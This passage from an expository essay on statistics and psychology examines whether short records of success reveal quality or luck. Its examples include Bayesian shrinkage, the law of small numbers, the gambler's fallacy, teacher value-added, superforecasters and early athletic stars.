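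A heavy tail in the results therefore doesn't show whether the tail comes from quality, luck or both. *How much does performance differ between people?* lists citations, start-up valuations, income and media sales as heavy-tailed outcomes. But single results have exactly the same distribution with normal quality and Cauchy luck as with Cauchy quality and normal luck, so we couldn't distinguish the two cases even with one result from each of a million performers.

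A second result from each performer can show whether extreme scores come mainly from quality or from luck. Performers who scored 10 the first time will typically score close to 0 the second time if quality is normal and luck is Cauchy, but close to 10 again if quality is Cauchy and luck is normal. An observer can group performers by their first result and check whether second results keep rising with first results, even among the highest scorers. She needs a large dataset because few performers score that high, and she should compare medians because a single wild result can dominate an average.

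This check works only if the later results don't depend on the earlier luck. A company whose product became the standard early on may go on selling well for years whatever its quality, so later sales of that product are weak evidence of quality. Its next product, in a market where the old advantage doesn't help, is a better test. Denrell and colleagues point to a study by Sørensen and Stuart in which firms patented more as they aged, but other firms eventually cited their new patents less. We would expect this pattern if old firms were often lucky survivors still benefiting from past success, but also if their knowledge had gone out of date, which is the usual explanation.

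## Do people make too much of short records?

The calculations so far assume an observer who applies Bayes' rule correctly. Most people judge a record by intuition instead, and in more than fifty years of research, psychologists have found that intuition about small samples is unreliable. A streak is still as informative as the calculations show, but someone who is excited about one may have read too much into it, which is the best reason to distrust them.

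### The law of small numbers

In 1971 Tversky and Kahneman described a belief they called the law of small numbers, that even small samples are "highly representative of the populations from which they are drawn" (quoted in Noor and Payró, 2023, *An Axiomatic Approach to The Law of Small Numbers*). Small samples often match their population badly. The name plays on the law of large numbers, the theorem that large samples tend to match their population closely.

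Rabin (2000) reviews the evidence that people expect small samples to match the underlying rate more closely than they do, in *Inference by Believers in the Law of Small Numbers*. In one study, Kahneman and Tversky told students about a hospital with about 45 births a day and another with 15, and asked which would have more days in a year when over 60% of the babies born were boys. Only 22% chose the smaller hospital, and 56% thought the two would be about equal. The smaller hospital should have about 55 such days and the larger one about 25.

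Someone who expects a short sequence to match the long-run rate will also expect a run of one result to be followed by the other, which is the gambler's fallacy. In an experiment by Gold and Hester, students heard the results of a series of flips of a coin with a red side and a black side, ending in four reds. They could then take 70 points for certain or gamble for 100 points on the next flip. Of the 30 students who would win on black, 22 gambled, but only 5 of the 29 who would win on red did. When the experimenters paused for 24 minutes before the flip, 16 of 29 gambled on black and 14 of 32 on red. The students seemed to think that red was more likely to come up again after the coin had rested.

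People make the same mistake with their own money. Unpopular numbers paid more in a New Jersey lottery because winners split each day's prize pool. Numbers that won twice within a week paid $349 on average, compared with $260 for numbers that had not won in the previous eight weeks. Only eight numbers won twice that quickly, but bets in Maryland's lottery showed a similar pattern on a larger scale. *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples* (Benjamin, Moore and Rabin, 2017) also found the law of small numbers in experiments that paid participants for accuracy.

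### Why two good years look too good for an average manager

Expecting a streak to end seems the opposite of being impressed by it, but in Rabin's model one mistake leads to both. Suppose a fund manager has good years at a rate θ. A believer in the law of small numbers imagines that the manager's results come from an urn of N balls, of which θN stand for good years, and that nobody puts a ball back after drawing it. After one good year, the believer puts the chance of another at

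(θN − 1) / (N − 1)

Some people expect even a short record to reflect a manager's true rate of good years, θ. A simple model treats such a believer as thinking that each year's result is drawn without replacement from an urn of N balls, of which θN are good. After one good year, the believer puts the chance of another at (θN − 1)/(N − 1), which is less than θ. For an average manager, with θ = 1/2 and an urn of four, this is 1/3 instead of 1/2. The urn refills after every two draws to keep the mathematics simple. The believer otherwise uses Bayes' rule correctly, and the mistake fades as N grows.

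Suppose a third of managers are bad, a third average and a third good, and they have good years 25%, 50% and 75% of the time, respectively. One of them has two good years in a row.

| Type of manager | True chance of two good years | Believer's figure | Correct probability of this type afterward | Believer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 6% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Average | 25% | 17% | 29% | 25% |
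| Good | 56% | 50% | 64% | 75% |

The believer underestimates the chance of two good years for every type of manager, by a third for an average manager but by only a ninth for a good one. The believer therefore finds two good years from an average manager more surprising than they should be, and becomes too confident that a manager who has them is good.

The mistake is more harmful when the believer studies a whole industry. Suppose every manager is average, so that a quarter have two good years, a quarter have two bad years and half have one good year and one bad. The believer expects two thirds of average managers to have mixed records. If he thinks some managers might always succeed and others always fail, he can explain the shortage of mixed records only by concluding that an eighth of managers always succeed and an eighth always fail. He will keep seeing differences in skill that don't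 exist, however many two-year records he studies.

A believer who has learned his prior this way will also misjudge the next manager. His imaginary differences between managers have a variance of 1/16, and the average variance of luck around them is 3/16, so his prior has a strength of three years. The shrinkage rule would then give a five-year record a weight of 63%, when the correct weight is zero.

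Rabin's model also shows how the same person can first expect a streak to end and then expect it to continue. In another of his examples, one manager in seven always succeeds, one in seven always fails and the rest are average. A believer with an urn of four has formed his prior by watching many managers for four years each.

| Good years so far | Correct chance of another | Believer's estimate |
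|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 56% |
| 2 | 72% | 80% |
| 3 | 81% | 84% |

After one good year, the gambler's fallacy makes the believer too pessimistic. After two good years, his exaggerated opinion of the manager outweighs the fallacy. Some of the jump between the first two rows is an artifact of refilling the urn just before the third draw.

With a long record the error can go the other way. A manager who succeeds 75% of the time will eventually have two bad years in a row. The believer thinks this is impossible for her, because an urn of four with three good years contains only one bad one, so he decides she is average. Noor and Payró show that this mistake depends on how the belief is modeled. A person who expects the whole record, rather than each short stretch of it, to stay close to the long-run rate never rules out the true rate.

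There is less direct evidence that people infer too much from short sequences than there is for the gambler's fallacy, as Rabin acknowledges. He describes a 1987 experiment by Colin Camerer in which students saw three balls drawn from one of two urns. One urn held twice as many black balls as red, and the other twice as many red as black. The students then traded assets whose value depended on which urn had been used. When two of the three balls were one color, exactly matching one urn's proportions, the students priced the assets as if that urn were more likely than it was, and this persisted after fifty rounds of practice. But Camerer found no significant overreaction when all three balls were the same color, which is the result most like a streak.

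A basketball example shows how such an inference can correctly detect a change but overstate its size. Bimbo Coles, a professional guard, made 37.9% of his shots one season and then, early in the next, 15 of 26 over four games. A newspaper called the turnaround stunning. He made 7 of 21 in the next four games. Rabin calculates that a 37.9% shooter has about a 76% chance of a spell like the first one at some point in a season of 348 shots. Yet Coles made 45.2% of his shots over the rest of that season. His shooting had apparently improved, but by only a little over a third as much as the first four games suggested.

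### Strength and weight

Other experiments have found that people change their minds too little. In the 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards and his colleagues found that people shown large samples revised their beliefs less than Bayes' rule required, which he called conservatism. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky proposed that a single habit explains both conservatism and the law of small numbers. According to Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, people attend mainly to the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme it is, and too little to its weight, meaning how much of it there is or how reliable it is. In a letter of recommendation, the strength is the warmth of the praise and the weight is the credibility of the writer.

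Suppose good performers succeed 60% of the time and poor ones 40%. Each success then multiplies the odds that a performer is good by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5.

| Record | Success rate | Likelihood ratio for good against poor |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 7.6 |
| 19 of 33 | 58% | 7.6 |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | About 3,300 |

The perfect record is no better evidence than 19 of 33, and far weaker evidence than 60 of 100, but someone who judges mainly by the success rate will find it the most convincing of the three.

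Griffin and Tversky found the predicted pattern in judgments about random samples. People overestimated the probability of a hypothesis when a small sample had an extreme proportion, and underestimated it when a large sample had a moderate one. They found something similar when participants predicted how they themselves and someone they had just met would behave in a series of games in which each player chooses whether to cooperate. Participants were overconfident about the stranger and slightly underconfident about themselves. A coach who has watched a newcomer for one afternoon is in much the same position as a participant judging the stranger.

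People also underestimate how reliable large samples are. Rabin reports that participants in another study by Kahneman and Tversky thought there was more than a one in ten chance that over 750 of 1,000 babies born on a given day would be boys. The true chance is practically zero. People who think luck produces such lopsided results that often will give too little weight to a long record.

### Weak signals and strong signals

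Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler suspected that earlier experiments had found mostly underreaction because they had used mostly strong evidence (*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, 2024). They told 500 people about two decks of cards, one with more diamonds and the other with more spades by the same margin. A computer picked a deck at random and showed one card from it, and participants gave the probability that the card came from each deck. Over 12 rounds, the strength of the evidence ranged from almost none to a likelihood ratio of about 20.

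The researchers measured the strength of a card, S, by the size of the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. On average, participants reacted as if the strength were

perceived strength = 0.88 × S⁰·⁷⁶

They treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two thirds as strong as they were. They went from overestimating to underestimating a card's strength at a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. The next table applies the formula to a newcomer with a 10% prior probability of being good.

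| True likelihood ratio | Treated as | Correct probability that she is good | Intuitive probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.16 | 10.9% | 11.4% |
| 1.6 (one basket) | 1.64 | 15% | 15% |
| 10.5 (five straight baskets) | 5.4 | 54% | 37% |

If people judged baskets as these participants judged cards, they would make too little of the newcomer's perfect start. They might make even less of it than the table suggests, because participants reacted less to several cards than to one card of the same total strength. However, participants were told what was in each deck. A coach has to guess how often good and ordinary shooters score, and could make a law-of-small-numbers error in guessing.

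Augenblick and colleagues propose that this pattern arises because people know which way a piece of news points but are unsure how strong it is, so they adjust their estimate of its strength toward that of typical news. This is shrinkage again, applied to the evidence instead of the performer, and it leads people to overrate weak evidence and underrate strong evidence. The effect was larger among participants who gave more erratic answers or were new to the task, which supports the explanation.

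A second experiment set the prior probability of one deck at 1/4, 1/3 or 1/2. The pattern held, and participants neglected the base rate only slightly. This suggests that people use a base rate fairly well when they are given one, but someone judging a newcomer seldom has one.

The researchers then asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning at various points in a hypothetical game. An early basket is weak evidence of who will win, while one near the end can decide the game. The fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter and underreacted in the fourth. Prices in betting markets on about 260,000 sporting events moved in a similar way, as did prices of options on the S&P 500 over roughly twenty years, so the error evidently persists even when traders have money at stake.

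Whether people make too much of a short record also depends on the question they are answering. Fan, Liang and Peng (2022), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, gave participants the same information and asked some questions about the underlying state and others about future outcomes. Participants underreacted when inferring the state and overreacted when forecasting the outcomes. After a newcomer plays a few good games, a coach might therefore be too cautious in judging her ability but too optimistic about her next game.

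### Why people expect some streaks to end and others to continue

A gambler who has seen five reds in a row at roulette may bet on black, but bet on a team because it has won five games in a row. His bets seem to depend on what he believes about the process behind each streak. Rao and Hastie (2023), in *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events*, cite a 2004 study in which Burns and Corpus described similar streaks in scenarios that differed in how random they seemed. The less random the process seemed, the more participants expected the streak to continue.

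But a coin and a new salesman also differ in that people know how often the coin lands heads but not the salesman's long-run success rate. Rao and Hastie ran six experiments to separate the two explanations. Participants saw sequences of eight results from a random mechanical device, a person pursuing a goal or a financial market. Some knew nothing about the success rate, some knew it was one of three equally likely values, and some knew it exactly. Six of the 18 sequences ended in streaks of two to seven identical results.

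In most conditions, the longer the streak, the more strongly participants expected it to continue. The exception was a mechanical device with a known rate of 50%, where they leaned toward expecting a reversal. Expecting a streak to continue is reasonable when the rate is unknown, so some of what looks like belief in a hot hand may be ordinary learning about quality. But participants also expected a person's streak to continue when they knew the exact rate, which is harder to justify unless they thought the person's form could change.

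### Could a good reasoner expect reversals?

In *Bayesians Commit the Gambler's Fallacy* (2024), the philosopher Kevin Dorst argues that even the gambler's fallacy may be rational. He considers someone who knows that a process gives each of two results half the time, but not whether it is steady, switchy or sticky. In a steady process, each result is independent of the last. In a switchy one, a streak becomes more likely to end as it grows, and in a sticky one it becomes more likely to continue.

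Her forecast should be a weighted average over the three possibilities. Suppose that after two identical results she gives probabilities of 40% to steady, 35% to switchy and 25% to sticky, and that the chances of the streak continuing under each are 50%, 34% and 66%. Her forecast that the streak will continue is then 48.4%. She slightly expects a reversal because she finds switchy more plausible than sticky.

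Dorst claims that people who start with no preference between the sticky and switchy hypotheses will, on average, come to favor switchy after watching a process that is actually steady. In one version of his model, the chance that a sticky streak continues is 58% after one result and rises by 8 points with each repeat, up to 90%. For a switchy process, these are the chances that the streak ends. We can use them to calculate how strongly each completed run of identical results favors one hypothesis over the other.

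| Length of run | Share of runs in a steady process | What the run favors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Switchy, by 1.4 to 1 |
| 2 | 25% | Switchy, by 1.4 to 1 |
| 3 | 12.5% | Switchy, by 1.1 to 1 |
| 4 | 6.3% | Sticky, by 1.7 to 1 |
| 5 | 3.1% | Sticky, by 3.9 to 1 |
| 6 or more | 3.1% | Sticky, by at least 35 to 1 |

Seven runs in eight slightly favor switchy, and the rest favor sticky, sometimes very strongly. After a short record, most observers will have seen few long runs and will lean toward switchy. Those who have seen a long run may be nearly certain of sticky, but nobody can be more than 100% certain, so the average still leans toward switchy. With enough data, everyone concludes that the process is steady, unless they forget some of what they have seen. The model also predicts that people will expect short streaks to end and very long ones to continue, as several experiments have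 found.

One objection is that the conclusion depends on the prior. If a third of the processes a person meets are of each kind, her forecasts are correct on average, and they look biased only because the experimenter has picked out the steady processes. But it is hard to defend giving a coin a one-third chance of being switchy. Dorst replies that a tossed coin has about a 51% chance of landing on the side that faced up at the start, so few people should be certain that flips are independent. Still, a one-point tendency is a poor reason to take strong switching seriously.

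The result also depends on which switchy and sticky processes the person has in mind. If the chance of a repeat depended only on the latest result, not on the length of the streak, the evidence for the two would be symmetrical and the effect would disappear. Dorst shows that the argument doesn't require a known long-run rate of 50%. He also fairly criticizes models like Rabin's for assuming a mistake without explaining why people never unlearn it.

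Researchers have since disputed whether the probabilities people state show the fallacy at all. In 2025 Xiang, Dorst and Gershman concluded that, when sequences are truly random, people commit the fallacy when they must predict a result, but not when they state a probability. If so, the fallacy would matter less for judging performers, since someone who thinks both results are equally likely loses nothing by guessing a reversal. *A Gambler’s Fallacy for Probability Judgments when Event Sequences Are Truly Random* reanalyzes the same data and finds strong evidence of the fallacy in the probabilities as well. It also finds that a later version of Rabin's model accounts reasonably well for both the predictions and the probabilities.

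### Which way should an observer correct?

An observer who can estimate a base rate and a likelihood ratio should use them, and has no reason to discount the answer because other people misjudge streaks. The research matters when she relies on intuition, her own or someone else's. It gives her a reason to change her opinion by more or less than she otherwise would, depending on the case.

Whether people make too much of a record can even depend on whether they see it piece by piece or all at once. Suppose a coach thinks there is a 10% chance that a newcomer is good, then watches her in twenty practice sessions, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 in favor of her being good. Together, the sessions should raise his estimate to 43%. If he revised it after each session as the card players did after each weak card, he would reach 68%. If he saw the whole record at once and treated it like a single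 strong card, he would reach only 32%. The calculation assumes that the formula for cards also applies to coaches, which nobody has shown, but it gives a reason to be wary of the judgments of people who follow a performer's results day by day.

Anyone who has judged how much performers differ by comparing many short records has probably mistaken some luck for quality, and should assume that performers differ less than they seem to. The right correction for a single performer depends more on the record. An intuitive estimate is more likely to be too high after two spectacular years than after twenty moderately good ones. An investor may even underrate a manager who has beaten the market in 12 of 20 years, because his record is unexciting.

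## How often do early standouts turn out to be good?

The hitters who led after 45 at-bats in 1970 mostly fell back toward the average, and few winning funds keep winning. Early results are more informative in some other fields. Researchers have compared the early and later results of teachers, forecasters and young athletes.

### New teachers

Many US school districts measure a teacher's "value added", the amount by which pupils' test scores rise beyond what their earlier scores and backgrounds predict. *Searching for Effective Teachers with Imperfect Information* (Staiger and Rockoff, 2010) examined this measure in Los Angeles and New York City, the country's two largest districts. An elementary class typically has only 20 to 25 pupils, so a teacher's result depends partly on who happens to be in the class. One-off events also affect it, such as a flu outbreak or a dog barking outside on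 test day.

The value added of two classes taught by the same teacher had a correlation of between 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.4, the middle of that range, the shrinkage rule gives one year of results a weight of 40%. This implies a prior strength of 1.5 years, compared with the 25 years assumed earlier for fund managers.

If quality and luck are both normally distributed, a correlation of 0.4 means that about 38% of the teachers in the top fifth one year will be in the top fifth again the next year, and about 72% will be above average. The next table compares teachers' records with their true quality.

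| Years of results | Weight on the record | Teachers in the top fifth who truly belong there | Teachers in the top fifth who are truly below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 52% | 14% |
| 2 | 57% | 61% | 7% |
| 3 | 67% | 66% | 4% |

A correlation between years could also arise because some teachers always get the easier pupils. An experiment in Los Angeles avoided this problem by assigning teachers to classes at random. A one-point difference in two teachers' earlier value-added estimates predicted a one-point difference in their new pupils' results. This match suggests that the estimates already allowed for luck correctly, because a one-point difference in raw scores from a single year would predict a difference of only about 0.4 points.

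### Is one year enough for a tenure decision?

Most districts grant tenure almost automatically after two or three years. Staiger and Rockoff simulated a school whose principal must dismiss a teacher or grant tenure after one year. In the simulation, teachers' lasting quality had a standard deviation of 0.15, measured in standard deviations of pupils' scores. First-year teachers were 0.07 worse than experienced ones, and 5% of tenured teachers left each year.

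The principal does best by keeping only the new teachers whose expected quality is above the staff average. In the simulation, this meant dismissing about 80% of new teachers, which raised the school's average value added by just over 0.08.

We can check the cut-off by hand. With a reliability of 0.4, first-year scores have a standard deviation of 0.15/√0.4, or 0.237. A teacher's expected quality is 0.4 times the score, so it reaches 0.08 when the score is 0.20 above the first-year average. About 20% of new teachers score that high.

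Under the same assumptions, about 41% of the teachers dismissed under the policy would be better than the average new teacher, and almost half of the teachers who truly belong in the top fifth would lose their jobs. The school would still gain, because a teacher with tenure typically stays for ten years or more, while a replacement is inexperienced for only a year or two. A school can therefore have good reason to act on one year of results even when they leave a lot of doubt about the individual teacher.

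When the principal could postpone difficult cases for up to four years, the gain rose to about 0.10, but she would still dismiss two thirds of new teachers after the first year. Forcing her to wait before dismissing anyone made the school worse than under the one-year rule, because weak teachers stayed longer. Even if value added had a reliability of only 20%, the best dismissal rate would be over 70%.

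Staiger and Rockoff assume in their simulation that a school can keep finding equally good recruits. Los Angeles provides some evidence for this, since it nearly tripled its hiring of elementary teachers in 1997 and the new teachers were no worse than earlier ones. But those recruits did not face an 80% chance of dismissal. Staiger and Rockoff expect teachers to demand higher pay for accepting that risk, but calculate that the policy would be worthwhile even if salaries doubled. They also acknowledge that value added is an imprecise measure of what principals want from a teacher.

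Principals seem to weigh estimates of their teachers' performance roughly as Bayes' rule recommends. Rockoff, Staiger and colleagues (2012), in *Information and Employee Evaluation*, studied a randomized pilot in which some principals received such estimates. Principals changed their opinions more when the estimates were precise and when they had been less sure beforehand. Teachers with low estimates became more likely to leave, and pupils' results improved slightly the following year.

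### Forecasters in the following year

The Good Judgment Project recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast world events in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. They gave probabilities, and the Brier score measured their accuracy by adding up the squared errors, with 0 the best possible score and 2 the worst. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes what happened to the 60 best performers from the first year, roughly the top 2%, whom the project called superforecasters. There were 85 questions in the first year and 114 in the second.

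The project had randomly assigned people to different kinds of training and teamwork, and it took the five best from each group, so nobody could qualify merely by being in a better group. In the second year, the 60 people selected worked together in five elite teams, and the researchers found no evidence of regression to the mean.

Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) argue in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that top forecasters should have fallen back if their success had been mostly luck. That they didn't is strong evidence of skill, but it doesn't show that luck was absent. Any luck in the first year should have made their second-year results somewhat worse, so something probably improved the superforecasters' work in the second year. The elite teams are an obvious possible reason, since their members were more likely than other forecasters to share relevant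 news and ask their teammates questions, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*.

Average Brier scores from the second year give a rough idea of how much teamwork mattered.

| Group | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained forecasters working alone | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Trained forecasters in ordinary teams | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
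| Superforecasters in elite teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the first week, ordinary teams were barely better than people working alone, but superforecasters were already far ahead of both. So ordinary teamwork can't explain most of their early lead. Elite teammates may have been much more helpful than ordinary ones, though. The project could have tested this by leaving a random half of the top performers where they were.

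*Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) cites two more figures from the book *Superforecasting*. The correlation between forecasters' performance in one year and the next was 0.65, and about 70% of superforecasters kept their status. If scores in both years were normally distributed with that correlation, only about 27% of the top 2% would stay in the top 2%. Help from the elite teams might explain some of the difference, as might a group of exceptional forecasters that a normal distribution doesn't account for.

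Correlations from other comparisons vary widely. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) collects the results below. Forecasters in the polls stated probabilities, while those in the markets traded on the outcomes and were ranked by their earnings.

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Two random halves of the same forecaster's questions, about 21 in each half (515 people) | 0.75 |
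| Two sets of 94 questions in a later tournament, volunteers from the web (326 people) | 0.36 |
| The same tournament's next season, paid online workers (547 people) | 0.54 |
| Poll rank in one season and the next | 0.37 and 0.44 |
| Market rank in one season and the next | 0.25 and 0.18 |

The correlation of 0.75 implies a prior strength of only about seven questions. But the two halves came from the same period, when a forecaster had the same teammates, training and enthusiasm. Some of these can change by the next season, so 0.75 probably overstates how much of a forecaster's accuracy lasts. The season-to-season figures also compare ranks instead of standardized scores, which may explain part of the gap between them and the 0.75.

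Market rank is the least stable measure, perhaps because a few large bets can decide a trader's earnings. It can still help pick talent. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov et al., 2022) found markets and polls equally effective at identifying people who would do well in an elite polling group.

### "Nearly 90% different people"

Young performers' early results can come ten years or more before their later ones. Güllich and colleagues combined 19 datasets covering 34,839 adults who reached the top internationally in sport, science, chess, music and other fields. In Olympic sports, where their data are best, 82% of athletes who competed internationally as juniors never did so as seniors, and 72% of senior internationals had not been junior internationals. They conclude that junior and senior internationals are nearly 90% different people, and they report a similar figure for the world's top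 ten chess players under 14 and the adult top ten.

These findings don't imply that early stars seldom succeed, or that early success is a bad sign, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that, of a million children, 1,000 are early stars and 1,000 eventually join the adult elite.

| | Early stars | Other children |
|---|---|---|
| Number of children | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Number who reach the adult elite | 100 | 900 |
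| Chance of reaching it | 10% | 0.09% |

Only a tenth of early stars reached the elite, and they made up only a tenth of it. Yet an early star was 111 times as likely to reach the elite as another child. Most of the elite came from the other children only because there were so many of them. In terms of Bayes' rule, early stardom is very strong evidence, but the prior odds of reaching the elite are so low, at 1 to 999, that the posterior odds are still only 1 to 9.

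Güllich and colleagues report that, across seven samples totaling 1.8 million athletes, the odds of reaching senior international championships were 49 times as high for junior internationals as for everyone else. Combined with the 18% success rate among junior internationals, this would put everyone else's chance at about 0.4%.

The "nearly 90%" also depends on how the review measures overlap. It counts everyone who belonged to either group and calculates the share who belonged to both:

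overlap = 1 / (1/P + 1/R − 1)

P is the share of early stars who reached the adult elite, and R is the share of the adult elite who had been early stars. In the Olympic data, P is 18% and R is 28%. So of every 100 junior internationals, 18 became senior internationals, and those 18 made up 28% of a senior group of about 64. Together the two groups contain about 146 different people, 12% of whom were in both.

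This measure can make a strong relationship look weak. If half of all early stars joined the elite and half of the elite had been early stars, the two groups would still be 67% different. Groups of different sizes can never be 0% different, because they can't overlap completely. The review reports that children in the top 1% for cognitive ability and adults in the top 5% for earnings are 99% different people. Even if all of those children had become top earners, the figure would have been 80%.

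### Did the very best start more slowly?

The review's most surprising finding is that the very best performers had weaker early records than those just below them. In one analysis, 508 world-class athletes had performed worse in their early years than 420 athletes who only reached national class. Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry had less citation impact early in their careers than nominees who never won. Chess players ranked in the world's top three were 48 rating points stronger at their peak than those ranked fourth to tenth, but had been 62 points weaker at age 14. The chess comparison involves only 24 players, but the direction is the same in all three fields.

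This finding is also compatible with early success being a very good sign. In another hypothetical population of a million children, 1,000 are again early stars.

| | Early stars | Other children |
|---|---|---|
| Reach national class only | 100 | 400 |
| Reach world class | 5 | 45 |
| Chance of reaching world class | 0.5% | 0.0045% |

Early stars make up 20% of the national-class adults but only 10% of the world-class ones. Someone who studied only these 550 adults would find that the best were less likely to have been early stars. But a coach chooses among the million children, and in that group early stars are about 111 times as likely as the others to reach world class.

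Güllich and colleagues consider whether the pattern is a statistical artifact of studying only people near the top. Restricting the range this way does weaken a correlation. If early and adult performance are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, the correlation among the top 1% of adults is only about 0.18. But it remains positive, so the researchers are right that this effect can't explain a negative relationship.

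A different selection effect can make the very best adults have a smaller average head start than merely good ones. Suppose an adult's level is the sum of a childhood head start and unrelated later growth, so that a bigger head start always helps. If head starts follow a normal distribution and growth follows the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, the arithmetic is the same as for quality and luck in an earlier section. Adults who reach a level of 2.5 had an average head start of 0.75, while those who reach 10 had an average of only 0.2. The very best adults are mostly people who improved extraordinarily, and they usually began with an ordinary head start. The Cauchy distribution is an extreme choice, but the same reversal can occur whenever growth has a sufficiently heavy tail.

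The researchers prefer an explanation based on how people train. When young, world-class athletes had practiced their main sport less than national-class athletes and other sports more, averaging two other sports over nine years. Among juniors, by contrast, the best had specialized earlier and practiced their main sport more. Nobel laureates, like world-class athletes, had broader backgrounds, having worked in more fields than winners of national awards. Music lacks data for measuring overlap, but a study of 911 operas found that a composer's operas were more successful when he had previously written in many genres, and less successful when he had written more of the same kind.

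Güllich and colleagues suggest three reasons why early variety might help. Children who try several activities may be more likely to find the one that suits them best. They may also become better learners by meeting different kinds of problems and teaching. And they may avoid injuries, burnout or being stuck in a field they no longer enjoy. On this view, intensive early training brings quick success but a lower peak, so early stars and future champions have often trained differently.

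The selection effect could also produce some of the training differences. If practice adds a limited amount to performance and growth has a heavy tail, the very best adults might have practiced less than those just below them even though practice helped everyone. In the study of hot streaks among scientists, artists and film directors, bursts of high-impact work consistently followed several years of working in varied fields or styles. This is harder to explain by selection because the pattern occurs within individual careers and doesn't depend on comparing more talented people with less talented ones. It still doesn't prove that variety caused the success, and a randomized trial of varied training would be much stronger evidence.

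The review advises training programs to look for above-average performance combined with varied practice, rather than select children for top early performance. Whether this is good advice depends on the choice a program faces. In the invented populations, a program choosing between a random early star and a random other child should clearly choose the star, but a program that considered only early stars would miss 90% of the future elite. Combining all the other children into one group obscures the comparison that matters most for the review's advice, which is between stars and children who are very good but not the best.

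### Help that follows early success

The 49-fold advantage of junior internationals is not a pure measure of lasting quality, because elite programs typically choose the best young performers and then train them more intensively. Some juniors may have succeeded later because of that training, just as children born in January get an advantage in Canadian hockey.

Someone who only wants to predict who will reach the top doesn't need to separate the two causes, provided that future stars will get the same help. A program deciding whom to train does, because if a child's high chance of success comes mostly from the coaching, another child might benefit just as much from the same place in the program.

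One way to separate an academy's effect from what selection reveals about a child is to compare children who just got in with children who just missed out. Suppose an academy admits the 20 best performers at a trial. The 20th and 21st are almost equally good, so a large difference in how such pairs turn out over many trials would probably come from the academy. If 10% of those who just got in reached the elite and 6% of those who just missed out did, a place would raise such a child's chance by about 4 percentage points. The 6% would still be far above the 0.09% for ordinary children in the first invented population, and most of that gap would reflect what the trial had revealed about the children who did well in it.

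Even this comparison has a weakness, because rejection may discourage a child or lead her to another academy. It also measures the value of a place only for children near the cutoff. The random assignment of teachers in Los Angeles avoided both problems. A teacher with good early results could not choose the new class, so its gains were a fair test of whether the teacher was still good.
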